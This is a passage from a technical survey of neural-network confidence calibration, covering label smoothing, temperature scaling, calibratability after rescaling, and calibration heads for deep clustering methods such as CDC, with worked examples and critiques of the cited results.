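Even the weakest smoothing more than doubled the number of confident errors in both networks. Sketches accounted for most of the additional errors in the ResNet-50 and about half in the ViT. Xia and colleagues did not measure ECE, so it is unclear whether these networks became better calibrated as their rankings got worse.

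### Which logits smoothing holds down

The softened target $(1-\lambda)\pi + \lambda/K$ rises with the true class probability $\pi$, so a network that matched it everywhere would rank its predictions exactly as it would without smoothing. Xia and colleagues look for the cause of smoothing's effect on the ranking in images that the network has not fitted well.

They subtract the gradient of the ordinary loss from the gradient of the smoothed loss, which leaves the part that smoothing adds. At the largest logit, it is

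$$\lambda\,(1-P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\lambda}{K},$$

where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. A positive value means that smoothing pushes the logit down. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.1$, the push is 0.085 for a prediction with a 5% chance of being wrong and only 0.03 for one with a 60% chance. For a single labelled training image, it is 0.09 if the network is right and −0.01 if it is wrong.

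Suppose the network is equally confident about two images, but has fitted one well and is probably wrong about the other. Smoothing then lowers the largest logit of the well-fitted image more strongly, so the likely mistake rises in the ranking. This effect is proportional to $\lambda$, which agrees with the finding that stronger smoothing does more damage.

Xia and colleagues checked this by comparing predictions with the same confidence. In the smoothed ResNet-50, the wrong predictions had larger maximum logits than the correct ones. In the ordinary network, the two groups had roughly the same maximum logits. The difference was harder to see in the ViT and DeepLabV3+, but clear at high confidence.

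The argument is persuasive but incomplete, because it describes the push a network receives during training, while the errors that matter occur on new images. A network that classifies every training image correctly receives the same push on all of them, so the imbalance must arise either earlier in training or from the way the network generalises. Xia and colleagues note that their measurements on new images match the prediction, and they call their account a potential explanation.

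### Repairing the ranking after training

The difference in logits also makes a repair possible, because a large maximum logit at a given confidence now suggests a mistake. Cattelan and Silva (2024) had proposed replacing the confidence with a normalised logit, and Xia and colleagues found that this works especially well for smoothed networks. The method subtracts the mean logit $\mu$ from every logit and divides the largest result by the length of the whole vector:

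$$u = \frac{\max_k (z_k-\mu)}{\left(\sum_k |z_k-\mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}.$$

They tried whole numbers from 1 to 8 for $p$ and kept the value that gave the lowest area under the risk-coverage curve on the tuning images.

The logits (4, 2, −2, −2, −2) and (6, 4, −3.33, −3.33, −3.33) both give a confidence of about 0.88. With $p = 2$, their normalised scores are 0.71 and 0.65. The second image has the larger maximum logit, so it moves down in the ranking.

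With this score, the smoothed networks ranked their predictions far better and kept their slightly lower error rates. The ordinary networks hardly changed, as expected if their maximum logits contain no extra information about mistakes. In support, Xia and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to a set of positive logits lowers the normalised score but leaves the softmax unchanged. Strictly, the proof does not cover the formula above, which subtracts the mean and so cancels any such addition. They argue in an appendix that real logits differ mainly in their few largest entries, as in the example, and their measurements show that the score falls as the maximum logit rises.

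The normalised score is useful for deciding which predictions to reject, but it is not a probability, so anyone who needs calibrated probabilities has to obtain them separately.

### Temperature scaling

The standard way to obtain them is temperature scaling, which leaves the trained network unchanged and divides all its logits by one number $T$:

$$\hat q = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_c e^{z_c/T}}.$$

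A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and one below 1 raises it. Dividing the saturated logits 10, 5 and 0 by $T = 5$ gives 2, 1 and 0, which lowers the confidence from 0.993 to 0.665. Dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the logits, so the predictions and the accuracy stay the same.

One chooses $T$ by minimising the log loss on labelled images that the network did not train on. The earlier derivative of the loss with respect to the scale of the logits shows what this achieves. At the best temperature, two averages over the held-out images are equal:

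$$\text{average of } z_y \;=\; \text{average of } \sum_c q_c z_c.$$

The left side is the logit of the true class, and the right side is the expected logit if the probabilities were accurate. On separable training data, the left side is larger at every scale, so no finite scale is best. On held-out images, the network makes mistakes in which the true class often has a low logit, so the best scale is finite.

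Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of classes within an image, but it can change which of two images has the higher confidence. At $T = 1$, an image with logits (3, 0.7, 0.7) has a confidence of 0.833 and one with logits (3, 1.5, −5) has 0.817. At $T = 2$, their confidences are 0.612 and 0.671. This reversal cannot happen with only two classes.

Temperature scaling has a single parameter and takes almost no compute, so it is a demanding baseline for training methods meant to improve calibration. If an ordinary network with a fitted temperature is as well calibrated as the specially trained one, the new training method is worthwhile only where no labelled data are available to fit a temperature. A fair comparison therefore has to apply temperature scaling to both networks.

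### Comparing networks after rescaling

In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks: Do Not Be Afraid of Overconfidence* (2021), Wang, Feng and Zhang found that label smoothing and an extra loss term that rewards spread-out outputs both reduce the calibration error of the raw outputs. But neither works well with rescaling after training.

In *Calibration Bottleneck*, a follow-up by two of the same researchers, Wang and Zhang (2024) call one network more "calibratable" than another if its calibration error is lower after both are recalibrated the same way. The next table shows the ECE they measured after recalibration, in percent, averaged over five runs. Each cell gives figures for two network designs. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

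| | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.44 / 0.64 | 0.83 / 0.76 | 2.61 / 2.73 | 1.43 / 1.66 |
| Label smoothing | 0.96 / 1.71 | 1.46 / 1.54 | 4.41 / 5.08 | 1.88 / 3.88 |
| Focal loss | 0.59 / 1.22 | 1.13 / 1.12 | 1.19 / 1.13 | 2.50 / 2.62 |
| Stronger weight decay | 0.77 / 1.01 | 1.03 / 1.03 | 4.60 / 4.04 | 1.66 / 2.68 |
| Progressive freezing | 0.55 / 0.63 | 0.58 / 0.48 | 0.93 / 1.09 | 0.96 / 1.10 |

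Label smoothing gave a higher ECE than ordinary training in all eight comparisons, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. Some of the absolute differences are small, but log loss was also higher with smoothing in every comparison, even though the smoothed networks were always slightly more accurate. Focal loss gave much lower errors on CIFAR-100 but higher ones on most of the other datasets.

One network can look better than another before rescaling and worse after it, as in this invented example. Suppose there are ten classes, half the images are easy and half are hard, and two networks, one trained with label smoothing and one without, each classify 99% of the easy images and 70% of the hard ones correctly. In the smoothed network, training has moved the logit leads of both groups towards 4.5, the optimum under smoothing.

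| | Lead on easy and hard images | Confidence | ECE | ECE at the best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12 and 5 | 0.9999 and 0.943 | 0.126 | 0.002 |
| Smoothed network | 4.5 and 4.0 | 0.909 and 0.859 | 0.120 | 0.108 |

The ordinary network is overconfident, but its confidence still differs widely between the two groups, and a temperature of 1.64 brings its confidence in each group close to its accuracy there. The smoothed network is almost equally confident in both groups, and no single temperature can restore the difference. Real networks may not behave this way, but the example is consistent with Xia and colleagues' finding that smoothing makes right and wrong predictions harder to tell apart.

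### Compression in the last layers

Wang and Zhang offer a different explanation for poor calibration after rescaling. They began with weight decay, which Guo and colleagues had found to improve calibration. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, increasing weight decay lowered the raw ECE up to a point. But the ECE after temperature scaling rose steadily, though it was almost always lower than the raw ECE. Choosing the weight decay with the lowest raw ECE may therefore give worse calibration than training normally and rescaling.

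To find where in the network the damage occurs, they froze trained networks and fitted a new linear classifier to the features of each layer in turn. Accuracy rose with depth but barely improved in the last few layers, gaining only 0.14 percentage points between the 15th and 17th layers of the ResNet-18. The ECE after rescaling fell at first but climbed steeply in those last few layers.

Wang and Zhang attribute this to over-compression, meaning that the last layers discard information about the image that they don't need to choose a class. They trained decoders to reconstruct the image from each layer's features, and the reconstructions suddenly got worse in the same layers. Stronger weight decay increased both the reconstruction error and the calibration error there.

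This is a correlation, and weight decay could affect the two separately. Stronger evidence comes from their own training method ("progressive freezing" in the table above), which freezes the layers one group at a time, starting with the last, so that the last layers train for only part of the run. It had a lower ECE than ordinary training in seven of the eight comparisons, and it also reduced feature compression in the last layers. However, shortening these layers' training could change more than compression, so the experiment doesn't prove that compression is the cause.

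### One question for all classes

*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) argues that temperature scaling often leaves networks overconfident because it minimises the wrong loss, cross-entropy. When a prediction is wrong, cross-entropy rewards a higher probability for the true class, which lowers confidence in the wrong class only indirectly.

The paper's approach, called Top-versus-All, replaces the problem with a single yes-or-no question, whether the prediction is correct. For an image with confidence $\hat q$, the loss is $-\log \hat q$ if the prediction is right and $-\log(1-\hat q)$ if it is wrong. The loss does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

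The benefit of Top-versus-All is clearest for methods more flexible than temperature scaling. One common approach fits a separate recalibration function for each class, to predict whether an image belongs to it. Of 25,000 labelled ImageNet photographs, only about 25 belong to any one class, which is very little data for fitting a function. Recalibrating the classes separately can also change which one has the largest probability and so lower the accuracy. Top-versus-All fits one function to all 25,000 images and does not change the predicted classes.

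For temperature scaling, the paper claims that the new loss gives a stronger gradient than the ordinary loss on wrong predictions whenever the confidence is above 0.5, but this is not always true. Suppose the logits for "cat", "dog" and "truck" are 2, 1 and 0, so the network predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.665. If the photograph shows a dog, a slight increase in temperature lowers the new loss at a rate of 0.84 and the ordinary loss at a rate of 0.58. If it shows a truck, the rates are 0.84 and 1.58, so the ordinary loss has the stronger gradient. With only two classes, the two losses are identical. With more classes, the claim holds when the true class has a logit close enough to that of the predicted class, which may be the usual case.

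### When people disagree about the label

The labels used to fit a temperature are normally one-hot, even when people disagree about the image. If 60% of annotators see a cat and 40% a dog, the majority label gives "cat" a probability of 100%. Fitting a temperature to such labels tends to make the classifier more confident than the annotators' votes support.

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured the effect on two datasets that record these votes. CIFAR-10H has an average of 51 annotations for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. ChaosNLI has 100 judgments for each sentence pair, where the task is again to decide whether one sentence entails the other. For three ResNets and three language models, he fitted one temperature to ordinary labels and another directly to half of the votes, then compared the two temperatures' Brier scores on the other half.

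| | Temperature for votes divided by temperature for labels | Difference in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 1.26 to 1.32 | 0.002 to 0.003 |
| ChaosNLI | about 2.2 to 3.5 | 0.045 to 0.134 |

In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the temperature fitted to votes was higher than the one fitted to ordinary labels and gave better scores. The difference in scores was tiny for photographs but substantial for sentence pairs. On one part of ChaosNLI, for example, BERT-large had a Brier score of 0.318 with the ordinary temperature and 0.265 with the one fitted to votes. Isotonic regression led to the same conclusion.

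The language result probably overstates how much the type of label matters. Dogah fitted the ordinary temperature on a separate validation set, while ChaosNLI concentrates on sentence pairs that people find ambiguous. The two temperatures therefore differ in the difficulty of their examples as well as in their labels. On the part of ChaosNLI with the largest differences, the models were right on only 50% to 53% of the pairs, so a temperature fitted on easier data would have been too low even with ordinary labels.

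### Calibrating during training

Other researchers try to make the separate recalibration unnecessary. Jordahn and Olmos (2024), in *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*, first train a network normally, then freeze the layers that compute the features and train new classification layers on the same data. On CIFAR-100, a wide ResNet had an ECE of 21.7% after normal training and 7.1% after the extra stage, with almost the same accuracy.

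Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the normally trained network only to 15.2%. That is surprisingly high, since Wang and Zhang report 2.6% and 2.7% for ordinary training after recalibration on the same dataset. The networks and measurement methods differ, but the high figure may still make the new method look better than it is. Jordahn and Olmos also did not rescale the networks that had gone through the extra stage.

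Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, also freeze the features and retrain the classifier, but they switch off a random subset of its weights in each epoch. In a preliminary test with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, this reduced the ECE from 4.1% to 0.8%. Their full method adjusts the share of active weights based on the gap between confidence and accuracy on the training images.

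*Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) combines training and calibration in one run. It treats the network and its calibrator as two players that minimise the same cross-entropy on the same batches, and gives the calibrator a lower learning rate so that the network adapts to it. The calibrator can be a temperature, but the simplest version uses the network's last layer. This version needs no held-out data and differs from ordinary training only in the last layer's lower learning rate. The table gives results for a ResNet-101.

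| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.50% | 0.64 | 65.04% | 2.98 |
| Ordinary training with temperature scaling | 90.50% | 0.38 | 65.04% | 1.78 |
| Label smoothing | 90.05% | 0.43 | 65.76% | 1.58 |
| Slower last layer | 89.94% | 0.38 | 70.46% | 1.08 |
| Slower last layer with label smoothing | 89.92% | 0.38 | 72.67% | 1.31 |

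On CIFAR-10, the slower last layer did no better than temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, it did much better, but it also raised accuracy by more than five points, and log loss improves with accuracy as well as calibration. The ordinary network was also weak, with an accuracy of 65%, well below the 74% that Wang and Zhang obtained with ordinary training.

Label smoothing also had a lower log loss than temperature scaling on CIFAR-100. This does not contradict the results after rescaling, because Kalampalikis and colleagues applied the temperature only to the ordinary network. Smoothing was clearly harmful in another experiment, where they trained one network to recognise 40 yes-or-no facial attributes. It raised the average log loss from 0.23 with ordinary training to 0.35, while accuracy was practically the same, at 89.9%. Ordinary training apparently left little overconfidence to remove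 here, since temperature scaling did not lower the log loss either.

### From classes to clusters

Like label smoothing, target-side mixing gives the loss a minimum at moderate confidence, although the minimum is at a higher confidence under mixing because the target describes pairs. Two-sided mixing is not much like label smoothing. Its equivalent in a classifier would mix the uniform distribution into both the output and the label, and the best output would again be one-hot.

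The imbalance that Xia and colleagues describe may well carry over. In the previous section's two-cluster example, mixing changed the gradient at the logit of a saturated image's own cluster by the following amounts, where a positive change pushes the confidence down.

| | Neighbour in the same cluster | Neighbour in the other cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Target-side mixing | +0.100 | −0.100 |
| Two-sided mixing | +0.001 | −0.497 |

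Target-side mixing holds down the confidence of images that agree with their neighbours and partly protects the confidence of images that do not. Label smoothing follows the same pattern, with correct predictions in place of agreement between neighbours. Two-sided mixing has little effect on the images that agree, but it removes nearly all the pressure that lowers the confidence of the others. If images that disagree with their neighbours are more often in the wrong cluster, both variants should make confidence a worse guide to mistakes. *I-Con* reports no results that would test this.

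A worse ranking would matter for methods that reuse confident assignments as labels, as SCAN does with every assignment above 0.99 confidence. Under target-side mixing with a weight of 0.4, the ideal confidence is below 0.8, so hardly any image would pass that threshold. Lowering the threshold would let more images through, but if the ranking is worse, more of their labels would be wrong.

The over-compression argument does not apply to the ImageNet experiments in *I-Con*. Those experiments use a single linear layer on fixed features, so there are no upper layers that mixing or weight decay could cause to discard information.

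Temperature scaling works on a clustering network with the same formula and does not affect the Hungarian accuracy. However, fitting the temperature requires labels, first to match clusters with classes and then to check which assignments are correct. Uniform mixing itself needs no labels, which is an advantage on unlabelled data, but choosing a suitable debiasing weight does require them, and anyone who has labels can fit a temperature instead.

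ImageNet has the labels needed for a fair test. One could train a baseline network with a mixing weight of 0 and a debiased network with a weight of 0.4, then use 10,000 validation images to match the clusters and fit a temperature for each network. The other 40,000 images would be used to measure the ECE and the risk-coverage curve. If the rescaled baseline did as well as the rescaled debiased network, mixing would have corrected only the scale of the logits, which can also be done after training by dividing them by a single temperature.

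## Measured calibration of clustering networks

The test proposed above for ImageNet needs labels, so it cannot be used when images are clustered because they have none. Clustering researchers usually have labels but withhold them during training, then use them to match clusters with classes and to measure calibration.

A network's own predictions cannot replace the true labels for fitting a temperature. The best temperature makes the average logit of the true class equal the average expected logit. If the predicted cluster is used as the label, its logit is the largest for every image, so its average exceeds the average expected logit at every temperature. The log loss therefore keeps falling as the temperature approaches 0, and every confidence approaches 1.

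In *Towards Calibrated Deep Clustering Network*, Jia, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured severe overconfidence in several clustering networks and developed a way to reduce it without labels.

### Training on confident predictions

Many clustering networks train partly on pseudo-labels, which are their own predictions treated as labels. SCAN's last stage uses every assignment with confidence above 0.99 as a pseudo-label. SPICE (Niu, Shan and Wang, 2022) first learns features, then trains a clustering network on typical examples of each cluster, and finally continues training on pseudo-labels.

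Suppose such a network assigns a photograph of a dog to the cat cluster with 0.992 confidence. The pseudo-label is one-hot for the cat cluster, and the gradient at that cluster's logit is 0.992 − 1 = −0.008, so the next step makes the network slightly more confident in its mistake. The true label would have produced a gradient of 0.992 in the opposite direction. Similar photographs also move towards the cat cluster, and some may pass the threshold and add more wrong pseudo-labels. Wang, Lu and colleagues, in *Self-Correcting Clustering*, identify this accumulation of misassignments as a weakness of most related methods.

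Pseudo-labels also remove the limit that training errors place on the size of a supervised network's logits. A network's predictions almost always match the pseudo-labels it has just produced, so its logits can keep growing even if 40% of the pseudo-labels are wrong.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Jia and colleagues trained a network with a single output layer block, or head, on its own most confident predictions. They had initialised the head so that it already produced good clusters. The table gives accuracy and ECE in percent. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its images sorted into 20 broad classes.

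| Accuracy / ECE | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After initialisation | 87.2 / 1.0 | 56.4 / 5.2 | 89.8 / 2.7 |
| After self-training | 93.9 / 2.3 | 59.7 / 31.6 | 92.6 / 5.1 |

Accuracy rose on all three datasets, but so did ECE. On CIFAR-20, mean confidence after initialisation was at most 61.6%, the sum of accuracy and ECE. If the trained network was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was 91.3%, so confidence rose by at least 29.7 points while accuracy rose by 3.3 points.

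### Accuracy and ECE on six datasets

Jia and colleagues compared their method, CDC (calibrated deep clustering), with several others. Most of the networks were 34-layer ResNets that started from features learned without labels. The exceptions include some of the SPICE networks, which came from models published by SPICE's developers. ImageNet-10 contains 10 ImageNet classes, ImageNet-Dogs contains 15, and Tiny-ImageNet contains 200. CC (contrastive clustering) uses no pseudo-labels.

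| Accuracy / ECE (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | STL-10 | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-Dogs | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 85.2 / 6.2 | 42.4 / 29.7 | 80.0 / 11.9 | 90.6 / 8.1 | 69.6 / 19.3 | 12.1 / 3.2 |
| SCAN before self-training | 84.1 / 10.9 | 50.0 / 37.1 | 87.0 / 7.4 | 95.1 / 2.7 | 63.3 / 26.4 | 27.6 / 27.4 |
| SCAN after self-training | 90.3 / 6.7 | 51.2 / 39.0 | 91.4 / 6.6 | 97.0 / 1.5 | 72.2 / 19.5 | 25.8 / 48.8 |
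| SPICE, second stage | 84.4 / 15.4 | 47.6 / 52.3 | 89.6 / 10.1 | 92.1 / 7.8 | 64.6 / 35.3 | 30.5 / 48.5 |
| SPICE, final stage | 91.5 / 7.8 | 58.4 / 40.6 | 93.0 / 6.3 | 95.9 / 4.1 | 67.5 / 32.5 | 29.1 / – |
| CDC, clustering head | 94.9 / 1.4 | 61.9 / 28.0 | 93.1 / 4.8 | 97.2 / 1.8 | 79.3 / 17.1 | 34.0 / 37.8 |
| CDC, calibration head | 94.9 / 1.1 | 61.7 / 4.9 | 93.0 / 0.9 | 97.3 / 0.8 | 79.2 / 7.7 | 33.9 / 11.0 |
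| Supervised, same initial features | 94.1 / 2.4 | 83.2 / 6.7 | 90.5 / 3.5 | 99.9 / 0.4 | 99.5 / 0.9 | 53.8 / 8.4 |

After its second stage, SPICE has an ECE within 0.3 points of its error rate on the first five datasets, which is what we would expect if its confidence were nearly 1 for every image. Jia and colleagues attribute this to a loss that applies the softmax twice and encourages sharper predictions. Their reliability diagrams for CIFAR-20 show confidence far above accuracy for both SCAN and SPICE, and the gap is larger than for a supervised network.

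SCAN already had an ECE of 37.1% on CIFAR-20 before it used any pseudo-labels, probably because its clustering loss rewards one-hot assignments. Self-training then lowered the ECE on four datasets, where it also raised accuracy. It raised the ECE slightly on CIFAR-20 and by 21 points on Tiny-ImageNet, where only about a quarter of the predictions were right. This fits the idea that self-training does most harm when many pseudo-labels are wrong.

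Jia and colleagues also cite CC's relatively low ECE as evidence that wrong pseudo-labels cause overconfidence. But CC has a higher ECE than the final version of SCAN on STL-10 and ImageNet-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, CC has the lowest ECE in the table, 3.2%, but its accuracy is only 12.1%. Its mean confidence there was at most 15.3%, so it had low confidence on almost all images, in line with its low accuracy.

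The CDC calibration head has the lowest ECE of the clustering methods on the other five datasets. The 2024 manuscript claims a roughly tenfold improvement over earlier methods, whereas the abstract of the 2025 conference version by Jia and colleagues claims fivefold on average. In the 2024 figures, the final SCAN network's ECE is 1.9 to 8.0 times CDC's, and 5.0 times on average.

Comparisons with the supervised networks are less reliable. The clustering networks were tested on images they had already seen, without labels, during training, while the supervised networks had separate test images for four of the six datasets. None of the clustering figures therefore measures calibration on new images.

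### A separate head for confidence

CDC has two heads on top of the same features. The clustering head learns from pseudo-labels and becomes overconfident. The calibration head has the same structure but learns from softer targets, and it supplies the final predictions.

For each training batch, k-means sorts the images into $K$ small groups by their features. The target for the calibration head is the average prediction of the clustering head within the group $Q_k$:

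$$\hat q_k = \frac{1}{|Q_k|}\sum_{i\in Q_k} p_i^{\text{clu}}.$$

Training then minimises the cross-entropy between this target and the calibration head's output for every image in the group. A second loss term spreads the images over the clusters. The gradient of both terms does not reach the shared features, so it changes only the calibration head.

The calibration head also chooses the pseudo-labels for the clustering head. With $B$ images in a batch and $C$ clusters, it selects the most confident

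$$M_c = \bar p_c \left\lfloor\frac{B}{C}\right\rfloor$$

images from cluster $c$, where $\bar p_c$ is the average confidence in that cluster. With 1,000 images and ten clusters, a cluster with an average confidence of 0.9 contributes 90 pseudo-labels and one with 0.5 contributes 50. A fixed threshold would select few images early in training, when confidence is low, and many wrong ones later, when it is high.

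The number of groups determines how much the targets soften. The target would equal the clustering head's prediction if every image had its own group, and would be the same for every image if the whole batch formed one group. Jia and colleagues used 500 groups per 1,000 images on CIFAR-10 and 40 on CIFAR-20, so groups averaged 2 and 25 images, respectively. The 2024 manuscript gives no rule for choosing these numbers. If its authors compared several values by ECE, the labels influenced the calibration after all.

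Their ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part at a time, show how much the other choices matter.

| Accuracy / ECE (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.9 / 1.1 | 61.7 / 4.9 | 93.0 / 0.9 |
| Both losses in one head | 94.8 / 1.8 | 57.8 / 21.2 | 93.0 / 3.0 |
| Gradient not stopped | 93.0 / 2.0 | 49.6 / 12.4 | 86.7 / 2.5 |
| Random initial heads | 89.4 / 3.3 | 44.4 / 11.9 | 73.3 / 17.9 |
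| Pseudo-labels for all images | 93.7 / 1.6 | 58.1 / 7.4 | 92.1 / 3.3 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.99 | 80.6 / 6.5 | 54.9 / 15.1 | 89.6 / 1.0 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.80 | 93.6 / 1.7 | 49.9 / 3.9 | 93.0 / 2.0 |

When one head is trained with both losses, the pseudo-labels push confidence up while the group averages push it down. This raises the ECE on CIFAR-20 from 4.9% to 21.2%. Letting the gradient from the group-average loss reach the features lowers accuracy on CIFAR-20 by 12 points. Jia and colleagues attribute this drop to unreliable information that some group averages carry into the features.

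Both heads start with k-means centres as their weights. On CIFAR-20, k-means on the initial features was 50.7% accurate, but a randomly initialised head on the same features was only 10.4% accurate, so its pseudo-labels are mostly wrong.

No fixed threshold suits every dataset. Of the four that Jia and colleagues tried, 0.80 gave the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 the highest on CIFAR-20. On CIFAR-20, 0.80 gave a slightly lower ECE than the full method, but its accuracy was 12 points lower.

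### Groups that cross a cluster boundary

Averaging the predictions for a group of images lowers confidence only when the clustering head assigns the images to different clusters. Jia and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of four images. In the first group, the head assigns every image to the same cluster, with an average confidence of 0.97, and the averaged prediction is (0.97, 0.03). The second group crosses a cluster boundary. The average confidence for its images is 0.70, but the head assigns some to one cluster and some to the other, so the averaged prediction is (0.45, 0.55) and the confidence falls to 0.55.

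They state this as a theorem and prove it for two classes with normally distributed features and a linear classifier. A shorter argument needs none of these assumptions. For any group,

$$\max_c \hat q_{k,c} \;\le\; \frac{1}{|Q_k|}\sum_{i\in Q_k}\max_c p^{\text{clu}}_{i,c},$$

because no single cluster can have a higher average probability than the average of each image's largest probability. The two sides are equal only if one cluster has the largest probability for every image in the group. Both proofs assume that the calibration head reproduces its targets exactly. A small network with smooth outputs will do so only approximately.

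Individual confidences may change even in a group that agrees. For example, four images with confidences of 0.99, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.95 all receive a target of 0.97, which keeps the average but removes their ranking.

Under a second theorem, the calibration head's ECE is no higher than the clustering head's if both heads are equally accurate, the clustering head is overconfident, and averaging does not push confidence too far below accuracy. In the group above, averaging lowers confidence from 0.70 to 0.55. If 60% of such predictions are right, the error shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05, but if 65% are right, it grows from 0.05 to 0.10. The last condition is that the two confidences add up to at least twice the accuracy (the manuscript omits the factor of 2, although the last step of the proof needs it).

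Neither theorem proves that images near a boundary are more likely to be wrong. The method would miss a mistake that a whole group shares. For example, CIFAR-20 has separate classes for fish and aquatic mammals, and a network might put dolphins into the fish cluster along with sharks. If similar photographs of dolphins are all assigned to that cluster with a confidence of 0.97, averaging leaves their confidence at 0.97. The method would also lower the confidence of a group that straddles a boundary, even if the clustering head had sorted every image in it correctly.

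The measurements suggest that shared mistakes of this kind were not common on CIFAR-20. The calibration head was wrong on 38.3% of the images. Its ECE was 4.9%, so the total number of mistakes in the overconfident bins exceeded the number implied by their confidences by at most 4.9% of all images. Predictions with a confidence of 0.97 should be wrong 3% of the time, so wrong predictions at about that level can have made up at most 8% of all images, or about a fifth of the mistakes.

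The ranking of predictions by confidence is a better test than the ECE of whether the method lowers confidence on the predictions most likely to be wrong. On CIFAR-20, Jia and colleagues replaced the group averages with label smoothing, focal loss or a penalty based on the L1 norm (a sum of absolute values). All three reduced the calibration error, and focal loss may have reached a lower ECE than CDC, though with much lower accuracy. But all three made the most confident predictions less accurate. Compared with the best of them on each measure, CDC lowered the area under the risk-coverage curve by 10.6% and improved the AUROC, the chance that a correct prediction has a higher confidence than a wrong one, by 8.6%.

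This supports disagreement within a group as a sign of error, but on only one dataset. A more direct test would compare error rates in groups that cross a boundary with those in groups that do not, but the 2024 manuscript does not report these rates. Instability during training may also be a sign of error. Li, Jia and colleagues report in *Learning from Sample Stability for Deep Clustering* that images whose features change from one pass through the data to the next are often misclassified. Measuring this instability might also help detect some of the mistakes that a whole group shares.

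### Local and uniform softening

CDC lowers confidence where similar images are assigned to different clusters, whereas target-side mixing in *I-Con* lowers the ideal confidence by the same amount for every image. Suppose a network reports 0.95 confidence for every prediction. For 60% of the images, similar images are assigned to the same cluster, and 90% of the predictions are right. The other 40% are in groups that split 60 to 40 between two clusters, and 55% of those predictions are right. Averaging lowers the confidence in the split groups to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. The table uses 0.775 for uniform softening, which is the ideal confidence at a debiasing weight of 0.4 with 1,000 clusters. It assumes that neither method changes the accuracies.

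| | Confidence where images agree | Confidence where they disagree | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No softening | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.190 | 0.219 |
| Local softening | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.046 | 0.155 |
| Uniform softening | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.183 |

Uniform softening has the lowest ECE, but only because the overall accuracy of 76% happens to be close to 0.775. Local softening has the better Brier score because its confidences separate the easy images from the hard ones. The confidences of real networks trained with uniform mixing would vary more, but the uniform share does not increase this separation.

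The two methods also soften different parts of the network. Uniform mixing changes the loss of the layer that assigns the clusters, and Alshammari and colleagues report that this raises accuracy. CDC softens only the calibration head and leaves the clustering head overconfident. When Jia and colleagues used their softer targets for the clustering head as well, accuracy on CIFAR-20 fell. These results do not conflict, because CDC's clustering head, unlike the linear layer in *I-Con*, also trains on one-hot pseudo-labels.

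The ECEs measured for CDC cannot serve as estimates for *I-Con*. CDC trains a whole ResNet on at most 200 classes, while the ImageNet experiments in *I-Con* train one linear layer on fixed DINO features for 1,000 classes. The *I-Con* baseline also doesn't use self-training, which is a major cause of overconfidence. However, its targets alone can produce saturated outputs, as the SCAN loss apparently does.

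### Later calibration heads

In *Calibrated Information Bottleneck for Trusted Multi-Modal Clustering*, Hu, Gou and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of a separate calibration head to data that combine several modalities, such as images and text. Their network has one clustering head and a calibration head for each modality. They too warn that noisy pseudo-labels may make the clustering overconfident.

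Li (2026) argues in *PEC-CDC* that CDC stays overconfident because its confidences still come from a softmax, which can assign a high probability to an image that fits no cluster well. Li replaces the calibration head with a teacher, which is a fixed, randomly initialised network, and one small student network for each cluster. Each student learns to reproduce the teacher's output on images from its own cluster. On a new image, a small squared error $E_c$ from the student for cluster $c$ suggests that the image resembles that cluster.

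However, the method converts these errors into confidences by the formula

$$\frac{e^{-\kappa E_c}}{\sum_j e^{-\kappa E_j}},$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. This is again a softmax, with $-\kappa E_c$ as the logits, so it depends only on the differences between the errors. With two clusters and $\kappa = 1$, an image with errors of 0.1 and 1.1 has a confidence of 0.73, and so does an image with errors of 5.1 and 6.1, which fits neither cluster. The method uses these confidences to select pseudo-labels, so the objection to CDC applies here as well.

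Li reports 92.7% accuracy for his method on CIFAR-10 and 89.1% for CDC, but his tables contain no ECE. Jia and colleagues obtained 94.9% with CDC, so Li's baseline may have been weaker than it should be.

In another experiment, Li replaced a share of the pseudo-labels with random wrong ones and trained for ten epochs. With 40% replaced, CDC's accuracy fell only from 90.3% to 89.2%. Random errors push the network in different directions and partly cancel out, whereas a network tends to repeat its own mistakes on similar images. Robustness to random errors is therefore weak evidence that a method can keep a network's own mistakes from reinforcing themselves.

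## Calibration under distribution shift

Nearly all the calibration errors reported so far come from images that closely resemble the training images. A new scanner at a clinic or a dirty camera lens can change the images a network receives. This distribution shift can make a well-calibrated network overconfident. It can also make an underconfident network look well calibrated, which complicates the case for any training method that lowers confidence.

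### The test sets

For image networks, researchers mostly use altered or newly collected versions of ImageNet.

| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet validation images with artificial damage such as blur, fog or compression, at five severities |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 new photographs, collected by closely following the original procedure |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 drawings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes |
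| ImageNet-A | 7,500 photographs from 200 classes that people recognise, chosen because a ResNet-50 finds them hard |

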